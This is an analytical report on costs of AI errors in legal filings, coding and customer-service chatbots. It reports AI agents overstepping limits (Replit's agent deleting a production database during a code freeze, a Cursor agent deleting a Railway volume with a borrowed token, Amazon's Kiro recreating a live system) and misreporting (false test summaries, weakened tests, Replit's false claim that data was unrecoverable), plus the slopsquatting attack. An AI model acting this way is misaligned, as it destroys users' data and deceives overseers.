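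Brigandi had no license to practice in Oregon, so a local lawyer, Tim Murphy, appeared in the case alongside him. Murphy said he "did not write, review, research, sign or submit" the briefs, but he still has to pay about $14,000 of the fees. Firms usually charge little to act as local counsel, and few are likely to price in the errors of a model they have never used.

Clarke himself called the case a "notorious outlier", and it belongs in a firm's estimate as a tail loss rather than a typical one.

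### What the Charlotin database counts

Robert (2026) recounts in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* that Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, started his database in April 2025 after noticing how little data existed on hallucinations in court. He includes a decision if the court discussed the use of AI more than in passing and found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material. He makes exceptions for some decisions in which AI use was alleged but never confirmed, and describes this as a judgment call.

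The database lists decisions, many of which contain only a warning. When Vaquill downloaded the data on October 12, 2026, most of the US entries (885 of 1,492) concerned people who represented themselves, and 587 involved a lawyer. Entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

By late November the worldwide total had reached 2,334, but the number of new cases seemed to be falling. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth through late November. Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better models and tools, and doesn't think there are that many cases "all things considered".

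Part of the apparent decline may be due to the time decisions take to reach the database. Robert's figures for 2026 add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 decisions from earlier years. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported that the database held only about 712 decisions in late December 2025, so Charlotin must have added about 230 of the 944, or about a quarter, after that. Some were probably a backlog from before he started collecting, but only 86 late additions would bring the third quarter of 2026 level with the first.

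The whole database's growth rate is less sensitive to this delay because it includes late additions. The database gained about five entries a day between mid-May and October 10, and about 3.4 a day from then until Robert's article on November 23. A real decline is therefore more likely than not, unless Charlotin had less time for the project that autumn.

His explanation is harder to confirm. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* reports that, in an experiment with eight generations of free ChatGPT models, GPT-5.1 invented 6.57% of its legal citations, a significant regression. Newer models have since replaced it, so both accounts may be right. Lawyers may also have become more careful, or judges may have tired of writing about the problem.

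The errors may instead have become harder to see. Robert links to a November story in Texas Lawyer on whether subtler mistakes are replacing fake citations. As *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) notes, the Fifth Circuit had already observed in *Fletcher* that the problem now often involves false quotations or false statements of law.

In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees, the defendants complained that the plaintiffs' brief contained invented quotations. The next day, the plaintiffs' lawyer admitted that he had revised the brief with AI without checking its citations, and he filed a new version. According to *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026), the new version dropped the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases. If false descriptions, which are harder to catch, are replacing invented cases, the number of court decisions about AI errors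 could fall while the error rate stays the same.

### Why the count is not a rate

Nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI, so the error rate is unknown. If US lawyers had made 100,000 such filings in 2026 by the time of Vaquill's count, the 361 entries would be 0.36% of them, but if they had made ten million, the share would be 0.0036%. The number of errors is also uncertain, because the count leaves out every false citation that no one noticed and every one that a judge noticed but ignored. The rise from 14 entries to 207 in one year could reflect more errors, wider use of AI, more suspicious opponents or all of these.

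The penalties are almost as hard to interpret. Only 158 of the 587 lawyer entries, or 27%, had a dollar figure above $1, and the median of those was $3,000, according to Vaquill's calculations from Charlotin's file. Similarly, only one of the 18 US entries involving lawyers that Charlotin dated between January 9 and 23, 2026 had a dollar figure at the time, a $7,000 costs order in Florida. Some of the others were still awaiting a sanctions decision, so their figures may have changed since.

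The $3,000 median also shouldn't be used as L in the expected-loss formula, because L is an average. The penalty in *Couvrette* alone raises the average of the 158 figures by about $700 but barely changes their median. Cases with no figure may still have had consequences for the lawyers, as in *Johnson v. Dunn*. The figures also mix fines with fee awards, so two entries of $7,000 may represent different kinds of loss.

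### Doubts about whether AI was responsible

On December 4, 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court decided *State v. Smith*, a criminal appeal in which the defense brief cited two cases that didn't exist. The lawyer admitted she hadn't checked the citations enough and couldn't explain where they came from, but said nobody had used generative AI to write that part of the brief. The court struck the citations and the arguments that depended on them, and referred her for discipline. It didn't determine where the citations came from, because she had the same duty to check them whether or not AI had produced them.

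A tracker run by the company Axis Intelligence nevertheless listed the case as an AI incident, although its own rules exclude cases whose origin is unknown. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) describes this mismatch and adds that the lawyer's denial doesn't prove that AI wasn't used.

Charlotin's separate database has looser rules, but the same doubt applies to some of its entries. Of the 587 US entries involving lawyers, 321 list the AI tool as "Implied" and 145 as "Unidentified", so about four in five do not name the tool. In one January entry, *Mendez v. City of Topeka*, the court had not determined whether the brief contained any hallucinations. Charlotin included it after his own citation checker, PelAIkan, flagged at least two. In Britain, the barrister Matthew Lee keeps a similar list, which reached 100 cases in October 2026 and counts suspected and confirmed cases together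 (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

Most of these attributions to AI are probably right, since people seldom accidentally invent a complete citation with a plausible volume and page number. The doubt matters more to a firm that wants to know how much AI adds to its risk, because some of the errors now listed under AI would have happened anyway. Lawyers misquoted cases and copied bad citations long before 2022, and courts rarely wrote about it at length.

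Of the 117 entries that name a tool, about 57 mention ChatGPT or another GPT model, but roughly 30 to 40 mention a product sold specifically to lawyers. A firm that relied on a ban on ChatGPT and trusted every other tool would have missed many of these cases.

### Costs that courts do not record

In April 2026 Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the best-known law firms on Wall Street, apologized to a court for AI errors in one of its filings. A $3,000 fine would be negligible for a firm of that size, but clients pay it largely for its care, and an apology for invented material is awkward to explain to them even if the judge imposes no penalty. The case also shows that money and staff don't guarantee a high catch rate.

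The first hidden loss is time. Someone has to answer the judge's order, check every other citation in the brief and often review the same lawyer's earlier filings. The firm can't decently bill the client for this work, and it may also have to write off the fee for the original brief. In *Farris*, the court denied the lawyer that fee.

Clients may also leave, or quietly send their next case elsewhere, and the firm may never learn why. Others may sue for malpractice. To win, a client generally has to show that the original case would have gone better without the error, which is difficult if the case was weak to begin with. That keeps many such claims small, but a client who lost a strong claim worth millions because of a fake citation would have a good one. (Whether the firm's malpractice insurance would pay depends on the wording of the policy.)

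Suppose a firm files 1,000 AI-assisted briefs a year, 10% of the drafts contain a material error, and checking catches 95% of the faulty drafts. The other five reach a court each year. If opponents or judges notice one in five, the firm has one public incident a year, which might cost the following.

| Cost of one noticed error | Assumed amount |
|---|---|
| Fine, at the median | $3,000 |
| 40 hours of lawyers' time at $500 an hour | $20,000 |
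| Fee written off for the brief | $15,000 |
| 2% chance of losing a client worth $1 million in profit | $20,000 |
| **Total** | **$58,000** |

Dividing that by all five escaped errors gives L = $11,600. The inputs are invented, apart from the median fine, and a firm should replace them with its own. But the fine would still be a small part of the loss under most plausible assumptions. Here it is 5% of the total, so a firm that counted only the fine would underestimate its loss by a factor of almost 20. The table leaves out tail losses, such as a large malpractice claim or a penalty on the scale of *Couvrette*.

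The weakest assumption is that four of the five errors go unnoticed. Software such as PelAIkan can check an opponent's citations automatically, including those in old briefs, which remain on file. If opponents noticed three errors in five, the expected loss would triple to $174,000 a year, even if the firm's AI and reviewers performed as well as before.

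## Estimating the loss in software development

A programmer can find many AI errors by running the code, whereas a lawyer has to look up a citation to learn whether it exists. If a model has invented a function, the program usually stops with an error message within seconds. A software company can therefore reach a higher catch rate than a law firm for the same money. But an error that escapes may cost far more in software, because a faulty update can go to every customer at once, while a brief goes to one court.

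### What goes wrong in code

Invented functions cost the least of any kind of fabrication. In many programming languages, the compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, rejects calls to functions it can't find. In others, the program fails only when it reaches the bad line, which can take months if the line handles a rare case, such as a refund on February 29, and no test covers it.

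False reports are harder to notice. AI agents now write code, run the tests and summarize the results. Because they generate the summary themselves, they may report that all the tests passed when some failed or never ran. An agent can also make a test pass by weakening it. A firm can guard against both problems by taking results directly from the testing system and not letting the agent edit the tests.

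A destructive command does its damage as soon as it runs, leaving no time for the kind of review that can stop bad code before release. The engineer Jack Vanlightly describes how Google's Gemini CLI agent deleted the files of a user who was only trying it out. The catch rate for such errors is zero unless the system blocks the command or asks a person to approve it first.

### How an invented package becomes a security hole

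Most programs depend on packages, which are bundles of code that other people wrote and published. Python programmers download them from a registry called PyPI and JavaScript programmers from one called npm, usually with a single command. Anyone with an email address can publish on either registry, and neither reviews a newcomer's first upload.

If a model recommends a package that doesn't exist, the download fails and the programmer loses a few minutes. But an attacker can ask the same model similar questions, collect the package names it invents and publish malware under them. The next programmer who follows the recommendation will install the malware, and the command will appear to have worked. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) credits Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation with coining the term "slopsquatting" for this attack.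 Older attacks relied on misspellings of popular names, which attackers had to guess. *PackMonitor* (2026) points out that attackers can now collect the names that models invent most often.

*We Have a Package for You!* (2025), by Joseph Spracklen and colleagues, is the best-known measurement of how often models name software packages that do not exist. The researchers generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models from 2023 and 2024. On average, 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open-source models. They found 205,474 different invented names.

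*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, April 2026) put the same prompts to five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. In 199,840 responses, the models invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they named. The lowest rate was nearly the same as that of the best model of 2024. Open models improved the most, with DeepSeek's rate of 4.8% close to those of its commercial rivals.

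Churilov's earlier versions overstated the rates, mostly because a package can have a different name in code from the one used to install it. Programmers install beautifulsoup4, for example, but import it as bs4. Correcting this and some smaller mistakes lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. The models' ranking also depends on the unit. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate per package named, at 5.0%, but the lowest per response, at 2.2%, because it gave no usable code for almost a third of the prompts.

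Stronger models have come out since April, and Churilov didn't test agents that can search a registry before they answer, so a firm with current tools may well see lower rates. But the 2026 models' training data may have included the old prompts, which would make the models look better than they are.

An invented package name is dangerous only if someone registers it. Churilov found that people had registered 25 of 2,282 invented names, or about 1%, within roughly six months. One had carried malware, which npm removed. Another 22 were published packages whose files Churilov did not inspect. Some of these may be harmless, since researchers also register such names to protect people. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had previously hosted malware.

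These figures allow a rough estimate. Suppose a firm's programmers use 100,000 AI responses a year and 2.7% of them name an invented package. In about 2,670 of those 2,700 responses, the download fails and the error costs almost nothing. Around 27 would install something, and if one in 25 of those packages is malicious, the firm would install malware about once a year. The true number could be much lower or higher, because the estimate rests on a single known case and attackers would choose the names that models invent most often. The loss from each malware installation is also hard to bound, because a programmer's computer often holds the passwords to a company's other systems.

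Checking that a package exists before installing it doesn't protect a firm once an attacker has registered the name. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) tested a detector on code from models that run on a programmer's own computer. Half of the packages it flagged already existed on PyPI as low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects, so an existence check would have passed them. *PackMonitor* proposes to stop models from writing nonexistent names, but this method could have the same weakness if it accepts every registered name as valid. A list of packages that the firm has approved is slower to maintain but doesn't depend on what strangers have uploaded.

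### Deleted databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr.AI, spent 12 days experimenting with a coding agent from Replit. The agent deleted his production database even though he had declared a code freeze, an instruction to change nothing. It then reported that the data could not be restored. Lemkin tried anyway, and wrote in a post reproduced by LatestLY (2025) that "the rollback did work".

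The false report could have done more damage than the deletion, because a more trusting customer would have given up on data that still existed. Lemkin had his data back by July 18, two days before Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded publicly. Masad offered a refund, according to NDTV (2025). Fortune (2025) lists the safeguards Replit added afterwards, including automatic separation of development and production databases and a mode in which the agent can only plan. The freeze had been only an instruction to the agent. With separate databases, the agent could not have reached the live data even by ignoring that instruction.

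A more serious case followed in April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses to manage reservations and payments. According to its founder (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*), the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. When it ran into a problem with login credentials, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud host, using an access token it took from an unrelated file. The deletion took nine seconds and removed the production database and the backups that Railway stored in the same volume.

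When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent produced a list of the safety rules it had broken. He calls this a confession, but it is weak evidence of why the deletion happened, because a model generates such text on request. The list is more useful as a reminder that PocketOS had written instructions against destructive commands, which did not prevent the deletion.

Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know that it could delete anything. He wrote that Railway offered no way to limit a token's powers. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed but concedes that the setup process didn't make the right choice obvious. Railway let people undo a deletion for 48 hours if they made it on the website, but deletions made by a program were immediate and final. Railway has since extended the 48-hour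 delay to programs.

PocketOS first restored a three-month-old backup. On Saturday morning, renters arrived to collect cars from businesses that had no record of them, and Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. By Monday, April 27, Railway had recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* calls the incident a 30-hour outage, but Crane's post gives 30 hours as the time he had waited for Railway to tell him whether it could recover the data. By then his customers were working again, with large gaps in their records.

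Crane doesn't put a price on the incident, but the size of such a loss depends heavily on the age of the backup, and that effect can be calculated. Suppose a rental service takes 200 bookings a day, and re-entering each one takes five minutes of work at $30 an hour. If the backup is a day old, the repair costs about $500. If it is 90 days old, repairing the same AI mistake costs $45,000. A token that worked only for web domains would have reduced the cost to nearly zero, because Railway would have rejected the command.

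### The dispute over Amazon's outages

Amazon and the Financial Times disagree about what caused an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, in December 2025. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarizes the newspaper's report that engineers let Amazon's coding tool, Kiro, make changes by itself, and that it responded to a problem by deleting and recreating a system customers used. The outage lasted 13 hours. Kiro reportedly had the same permissions as a human operator, and no second engineer had to approve its changes.

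In a public reply, Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the outage affected only one service in one of 39 regions: Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend. It also said that no customer had contacted the company about the outage, and called the newspaper's claim of a second AWS outage "entirely false". Amazon nevertheless made peer review mandatory for access to production systems.

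Both accounts of the December outage could be true, since someone gave the tool too much access and the tool then used it badly. Amazon is right that a person or an ordinary script with that access could have caused the same outage. But to estimate its losses, a firm also has to know how often a person, a script and an AI tool would each cause one, and Amazon's reply doesn't address that.

The argument resumed in March 2026 over internal Amazon documents that had named "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents". Someone removed the reference before the meeting about the incidents, according to CNBC and Financial Times reports cited by Fortune (2026). Amazon answered that only one of the incidents involved AI and that AI did not cause it. Amazon sells Kiro to other companies, so it has a commercial reason to prefer this explanation.

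The original wording would not prove much either. Amazon's leadership wanted 80% of its developers to use AI tools every week, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. At a company that meets that target, most incidents will involve AI-assisted changes even if AI makes the code no worse. Ordinary automation can also cause larger failures. Amazon blamed a bug in its automation software for a 15-hour outage in October 2025 that disrupted Snapchat, Venmo and other services.

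### Comparing AI-written and human-written code

A firm that wants to know whether AI adds defects should compare the incident rates of AI-assisted and other code changes instead of counting incidents. Suppose that 8,000 of its 10,000 changes in a year are AI-assisted and that 40 of its 50 incidents come from those changes. The incident rate is 0.5% for both groups, even though AI was involved in 80% of the incidents.

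Even defect rates can mislead. Programmers may give the AI easier tasks, which makes its code look safer than it is. AI-written changes may also be longer. If they have twice as many lines but the same number of defects per line, they will have twice as many defects per change, and a report could truthfully publish either result. Counting warnings from automatic scanners can overstate the risk, because many of them concern code that never harms anyone. Comparisons from companies that sell these scanners deserve particular caution, because those companies profit if AI code looks dangerous.

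The fairest test would randomly assign similar tasks to programmers with and without AI, then follow the code for several months after release, but few firms will want to work that way. An easier substitute is to record how much of each change the AI wrote and who reviewed it. This record should be made before anything breaks, because after an outage people have reasons to attribute it to one cause or another, as the dispute at Amazon suggests.

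### Why one escaped error can cost so much

Suppose a company makes 10,000 AI-assisted changes a year. If 10% contain a material error and the company's tests and reviewers catch 99% of those, ten errors reach customers. Nine of them might cost $1,000 each, because engineers notice quickly and restore the previous version. The tenth might overcharge two million users by ten cents each and cost $200,000 in refunds. The total loss is $209,000, or $20,900 per escaped error. The law firm in the earlier example caught only 95% of its errors, but its average loss per escaped error was lower, at $11,600.

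Releasing updates gradually can reduce the largest of these losses. If the company sends each update to 1% of its users first and notices the overcharge then, the refunds come to $2,000 instead of $200,000. This works only for errors that show up quickly, not for a security hole that attackers find a year later or a rounding mistake that no customer notices.

When the same model writes both the code and the tests, the tests can miss errors that come from misreading the requirements. If the model takes "30 days" to mean calendar days and the contract means business days, the code will be wrong and the tests will still pass. Tests that catch 99% of crashes can therefore catch a much smaller share of misunderstandings.

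### What a machine-checked proof guarantees

Tests cover only some of the inputs a program might receive. Formal verification proves mathematically that a program has a certain property for every input within stated limits. It used to take a great deal of labor. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took about 20 person-years.

In October 2026 Anthropic and the company Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

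The project started from fuzz tests, which are short programs that feed random data to a library to try to crash it. Software turned 239 of these into mathematical statements that the test program will finish normally, without a memory error or a failed internal check, for any input under 64 megabytes. Claude then wrote the proofs, and a proof checker called Rocq verified every step. A typical proof runs to about 600,000 lines, but hardly anyone needs to read them. Hallucinations in a proof waste only some computing time. As Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction*, they don't matter because the checker rejects the invalid step and the model has to try again.

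Claude also found and patched hundreds of bugs. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) mentions a memory flaw in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. An agent told to prove that a program never crashes could cheat by removing the program's functionality, so the project penalized patches and logged them for auditing.

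A "verified library" can still have bugs that its proofs don't cover. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a small library that lets a program read data in pieces. Its fuzz test opens the data, reads once and closes it, and one can prove that this never crashes. The proof is correct, but it covers only the first read. The library checks each request against the total size of the data instead of what is left. If a program reads 40 bytes from a 64-byte source and then asks for another 40, it gets the remaining 24 bytes plus 16 from beyond the end, which may belong to something else.

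The example shows that the proof could miss such a bug, but Lim and colleagues made up this library, so it doesn't show that any of the 123 real ones has one. To address this, they propose a broader test program that makes every permitted sequence of calls, and they have published such programs for 29 libraries. Proving these programs correct is harder because the proof has to account for the library's state through sequences of any length.

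The proofs are also limited to single-threaded programs compiled for RISC-V processors and running on a mathematical model of Linux. They don't cover the compiled code a company runs when it uses the same library on ordinary Intel servers, because that code is different. Where Claude patched a bug first, the proof covers only the patched version, so it doesn't help anyone who still runs the old one.

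A program can also be wrong without crashing, for example when an online shop charges a customer twice. Such logic bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect, according to Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026). Some of the fuzz tests check for more than crashes, for example that a file is unchanged after compression and decompression, and the proofs then cover that as well. For most business rules, however, someone first has to write down what the program should do. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that writing these specifications has become the bottleneck as proofs get cheaper. Their company sells verification services, but their argument holds regardless. If a model misreads the refund policy and writes the specification to match, the checker will accept a proof that the software follows the wrong policy.

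A firm should therefore estimate which of its losses a proof could have prevented. If software errors cost it $200,000 a year and crashes and memory errors account for 15% of that, proving its code free of both would save at most $30,000 a year.

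## Estimating the loss in customer service

A lawyer can check a brief before filing it, and a programmer can run code before releasing it, but a support chatbot's answer normally goes straight to the customer. Unless software automatically blocks some answers, almost no errors are caught before the customer reads them. The firm protects itself mostly by noticing bad answers quickly and limiting what they can cost.

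The expensive errors are false statements about the firm's own policies, prices and promises, because customers act on them. If a chatbot promises too much, a customer may buy something because of the promise and later ask the firm to keep it. The firm then either pays or risks a lawsuit. If the chatbot invents a restriction, the customer has nothing to claim and may leave. Those losses are harder to trace, because few people explain why they stopped buying.

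### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claim that Christopher Rivers decided at British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on November 11, 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The airline offered reduced fares after a death in the immediate family. Its chatbot said that customers who had "already travelled" could still get the reduced rate if they sent in a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the answer linked to a page with the rule that the airline would not consider requests after the trip.

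Moffatt bought two one-way tickets at full price and applied for the discount on November 17. On February 8, 2023, after many emails, an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still didn't pay the refund.

Air Canada argued before the tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers wrote that this in effect made the chatbot "a separate legal entity" and called it "a remarkable submission". Later accounts, such as PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), describe the airline as saying that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, but that was Rivers's reading of the argument. The argument itself was broader, since it would also have excused the airline for what its human employees said.

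Rivers treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation, which has five parts. The company must owe the customer a duty of care, its statement must be untrue or misleading, and it must have been careless in making it. The customer must also have reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. Rivers found that a company owes this duty to its customers and that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to keep its chatbot accurate. The airline pointed out that the correct rule was on its website, but Rivers replied that customers had no reason to trust one part of the site more than another or to check them against each other. He also accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute knowing that the full fare would apply.

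Some of the airline's defenses failed for lack of evidence. It relied on contract terms that it never submitted, and it gave no figure for the reduced fare, so Rivers accepted Moffatt's figure of C$380 each way before taxes and charges. A company that submits its terms might do better.

The award consisted of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees, or C$812.02 in total. (Rivers made two C$10 slips in his arithmetic, both at Moffatt's expense. The amounts he listed give damages of C$670.88.)

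Moffatt seems to have qualified for the discount, because the airline objected to how Moffatt applied and not to the reason for the trip. If the chatbot had given the right answer, Moffatt would probably have requested the reduced fare before flying and paid the same low price. Honoring the wrong answer would then have cost Air Canada no more than giving the right one. Refusing added C$161.14 in interest and fees, as well as staff time and bad publicity.

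The chatbot may have repeated a bad script written by an employee rather than fabricated its answer. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, and the conversation took place 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes the ruling as a small step from earlier law about pre-programmed tools. Rivers's reasoning applies equally to a static page, a script and a language model, so a firm gains nothing by showing which of them was wrong.

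### Why C$812 matters

The *Moffatt* ruling has little formal authority. Business Law Today notes that it isn't a court decision. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it "a low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis, though he expected many similar cases. Lawyers outside Canada still use it as a starting point. Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha (2026) did so for South African companies in *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability*.

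The amount matters because a chatbot can repeat one mistake to every customer who asks. Air Canada admitted the mistake 89 days after Moffatt's chat. If ten customers a day had received the same answer in that time and all had claimed C$650.88, the airline would have owed about C$579,000. The decision does not give the real number of customers, and many would never have claimed. But a widely reported ruling makes it easier for the next customer to claim.

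In June 2026, the Regional Court of Munich held Google directly liable for its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, according to *You can't blame the AI* (Heaton, 2026). The summaries had falsely tied two publishers to scams and subscription traps. Google argued that users know AI can be wrong and can check the sources. The court rejected that argument, much as Rivers had rejected the idea that Moffatt should have checked another page.

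That case concerned a search engine, and the injured parties were businesses the AI described, not customers asking it for help. Google said it would challenge the judgment and insisted that most of its summaries were accurate and the errors isolated, according to TechCentral's *Google on the hook for what its AI tells users, court rules* (2026). Even if most summaries are accurate, that doesn't help a publisher if a false one appears whenever someone searches for its name.

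### An invented login policy

In April 2025, users of the coding tool Cursor were getting logged out when they switched devices. When one of them asked customer support, an AI bot called Sam replied by email that Cursor allowed "one device per subscription as a core security feature", according to eWeek. Fortune reported that no such policy existed.

The AI support agent's answer was believable because it explained a real problem. The user posted about it on Reddit, where others took it as official confirmation of a rule that would disrupt their daily work. Several announced they had canceled their subscriptions, according to Ars Technica's *Company apologizes after AI support agent invents policy that causes user uproar* (2025).

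The size of this loss is uncertain because accounts of the cancellations range from "several" users announcing them on Reddit to "a wave" in Fortune. Individual plans start at $20 a month, according to Sacra's *Cursor expands into enterprise licensing*. At that price, Cursor lost $2,400 in revenue if ten people left who would otherwise have stayed for another year, and $240,000 if 1,000 did. The lost profit would be smaller, since Cursor no longer pays for those customers' use of AI models.

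A company in this position can narrow the range by comparing that week's cancellations with those of a normal week. If 2,000 customers usually cancel and 2,600 cancelled after the false email, the best estimate of the loss is 600 customers, minus any who came back after the correction. This method also counts people who left without complaining.

At Cursor, much of the repetition of the bot's wrong answer came from customers. An error can therefore be repeated even if a firm's bot makes it only once, provided the customer who receives it has an audience.

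### What Klarna has measured

A firm has to weigh such losses against the money a chatbot saves, and most public figures on savings come from the companies themselves. In 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna said its customer-service bot matched human agents on customer satisfaction and resolved requests more accurately, according to TechRadar's *Europe's largest fintech firm froze recruitment*. Klarna later told Big Technology that the bot had 25% fewer repeat inquiries and finished a chat in two minutes on average, compared with 11 for human agents.

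None of these figures is an error rate. Customers usually rate a chat before they find out whether the answer was true. Moffatt might well have given Air Canada's chatbot a high rating on the day of the booking. Repeat inquiries fall when a bot solves more problems, but they also fall when customers believe a false answer or give up. The reason they fall also affects the bill if a vendor charges per resolved case. The bot takes about two-thirds of the chats, probably the easier ones, so a fair comparison would give human agents and the bot the same questions and have experts grade the answers.

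Klarna's savings are also hard to verify. In late 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the bot did the work of 853 full-time agents and had saved $60 million (Customer Experience Dive, 2025). In the same quarter, customer service and operations cost Klarna $50 million, up from $42 million a year earlier. The bot could still have saved money if Klarna would have spent even more without it, but nobody outside the company can observe what it would have spent.

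In its latest results, for the second quarter of 2026, Klarna (2026) reported customer service and operations costs of $58 million, up 14% from $51 million. Revenue grew by 27%, so the cost per dollar of revenue fell by about 10%. But the number of active customers grew by only 8%, so the cost per customer rose by about 5%. The cost per customer is arguably the better measure of service costs, though customers who use Klarna more often will also have more questions.

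In its fourth-quarter results, Klarna (2026) also reported that its headcount had fallen 49% since 2022. This figure covers the whole company. Klarna had outsourced some of its customer service, so replacing an outsourced agent with a bot doesn't reduce its headcount.

In May 2025 Klarna resumed recruiting people for customer service, and its chief executive, Siemiatkowski, said customers should always be able to reach a human. He told Bloomberg that too much emphasis on cost had lowered quality. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Customer Experience Dive that customers had complained of generic answers and that Klarna had lost experienced staff. Siemiatkowski had promoted the bot, so his admission is fairly strong evidence of a quality problem, but neither he nor Leggett gave an error rate.

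IBTimes UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire* (2026) still counted Klarna among the companies that were rehiring in November 2026. Klarna hired people for the harder conversations while the bot's workload grew from the equivalent of 700 agents to 853, so "reversal" is too strong a word.

### The jobs that Commonwealth Bank cut too early

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 90 jobs, 45 of which it planned to replace with an AI voice bot on its customer inquiries line (American Banker, *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*). The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week (Digital Watch, *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after union pressure*). The staff's union replied that calls were rising and that managers were offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones (Finance Sector Union,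 *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains*).

Both could be right, because a bot can take 2,000 calls a week while the total grows by more than that. But the bank's own figure was a weak basis for cutting 45 jobs. It works out to about nine calls per working day for each of the 45 people. An employee who took 40 calls a day would handle 200 a week, so the bot would have replaced about ten people. The bank may have expected the bot to take more calls later, or the calls may have been unusually long.

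The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank conceded that workloads had increased and let the affected employees stay, according to *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after Fair Work challenge* (2025). The bank told Information Age that declaring the jobs redundant had been a mistake (*CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts, admits error*). Its chief executive, Matt Comyn, said the bank had apologized.

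The bank misjudged how much work the bot would save, and nothing in the dispute suggests that the bot gave customers false information. A firm should budget for the risk of overestimating savings separately from L, because it may have to pay for overtime and rehiring even if every answer is correct. In July 2026, the bank was still planning to extend an AI agent that connects customers to support, according to iTnews' *CBA to take AI orchestration agent beyond its retail bank*.

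### Small refunds and a repeated mistake

Suppose a retailer's chatbot handles a million chats a year and makes a small error in 0.5% of them. The errors are unrelated to one another, and the retailer gives each affected customer a $20 goodwill refund. The 5,000 refunds add up to a loss of $100,000 a year, which is easy to predict and budget for.

Now suppose the retailer makes a $60 delivery charge nonrefundable, but the chatbot keeps telling customers that they can get it back. Two hundred customers a day ask about it, a quarter of them act on the answer, and the retailer decides to refund them. Each wrong answer then costs $15 on average, less than a goodwill refund, but the total depends on how long the mistake lasts.

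| Retailer notices after | Customers given the wrong answer | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 200 | $3,000 |
| 7 days | 1,400 | $21,000 |
| 50 days | 10,000 | $150,000 |
| 89 days, as at Air Canada | 17,800 | $267,000 |

Noticing the error after a week instead of 50 days saves the retailer $129,000. Halving the rate of small errors saves only $50,000 a year and may require a better model. Testing before launch wouldn't catch the error, because the chatbot's answer was correct until the policy changed.

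This comparison assumes that such a mistake happens every year. If it happened once in five years, it would cost an average of $30,000 a year, less than the small refunds. The two losses would be equal if it happened in two years out of three. But even a rare repeated mistake can hurt a small firm more than the small refunds do, because the firm loses the whole $150,000 at once.

Complaints are a slow way to find such mistakes. A customer given a generous answer is happy until the firm refuses to honor it, and one told of a false restriction may never write again. Moffatt emailed Air Canada a screenshot of the chat 86 days after it took place, and the airline admitted the mistake three days later. A firm could shorten the delay by sending every complaint that quotes the chatbot to someone who can correct the chatbot.

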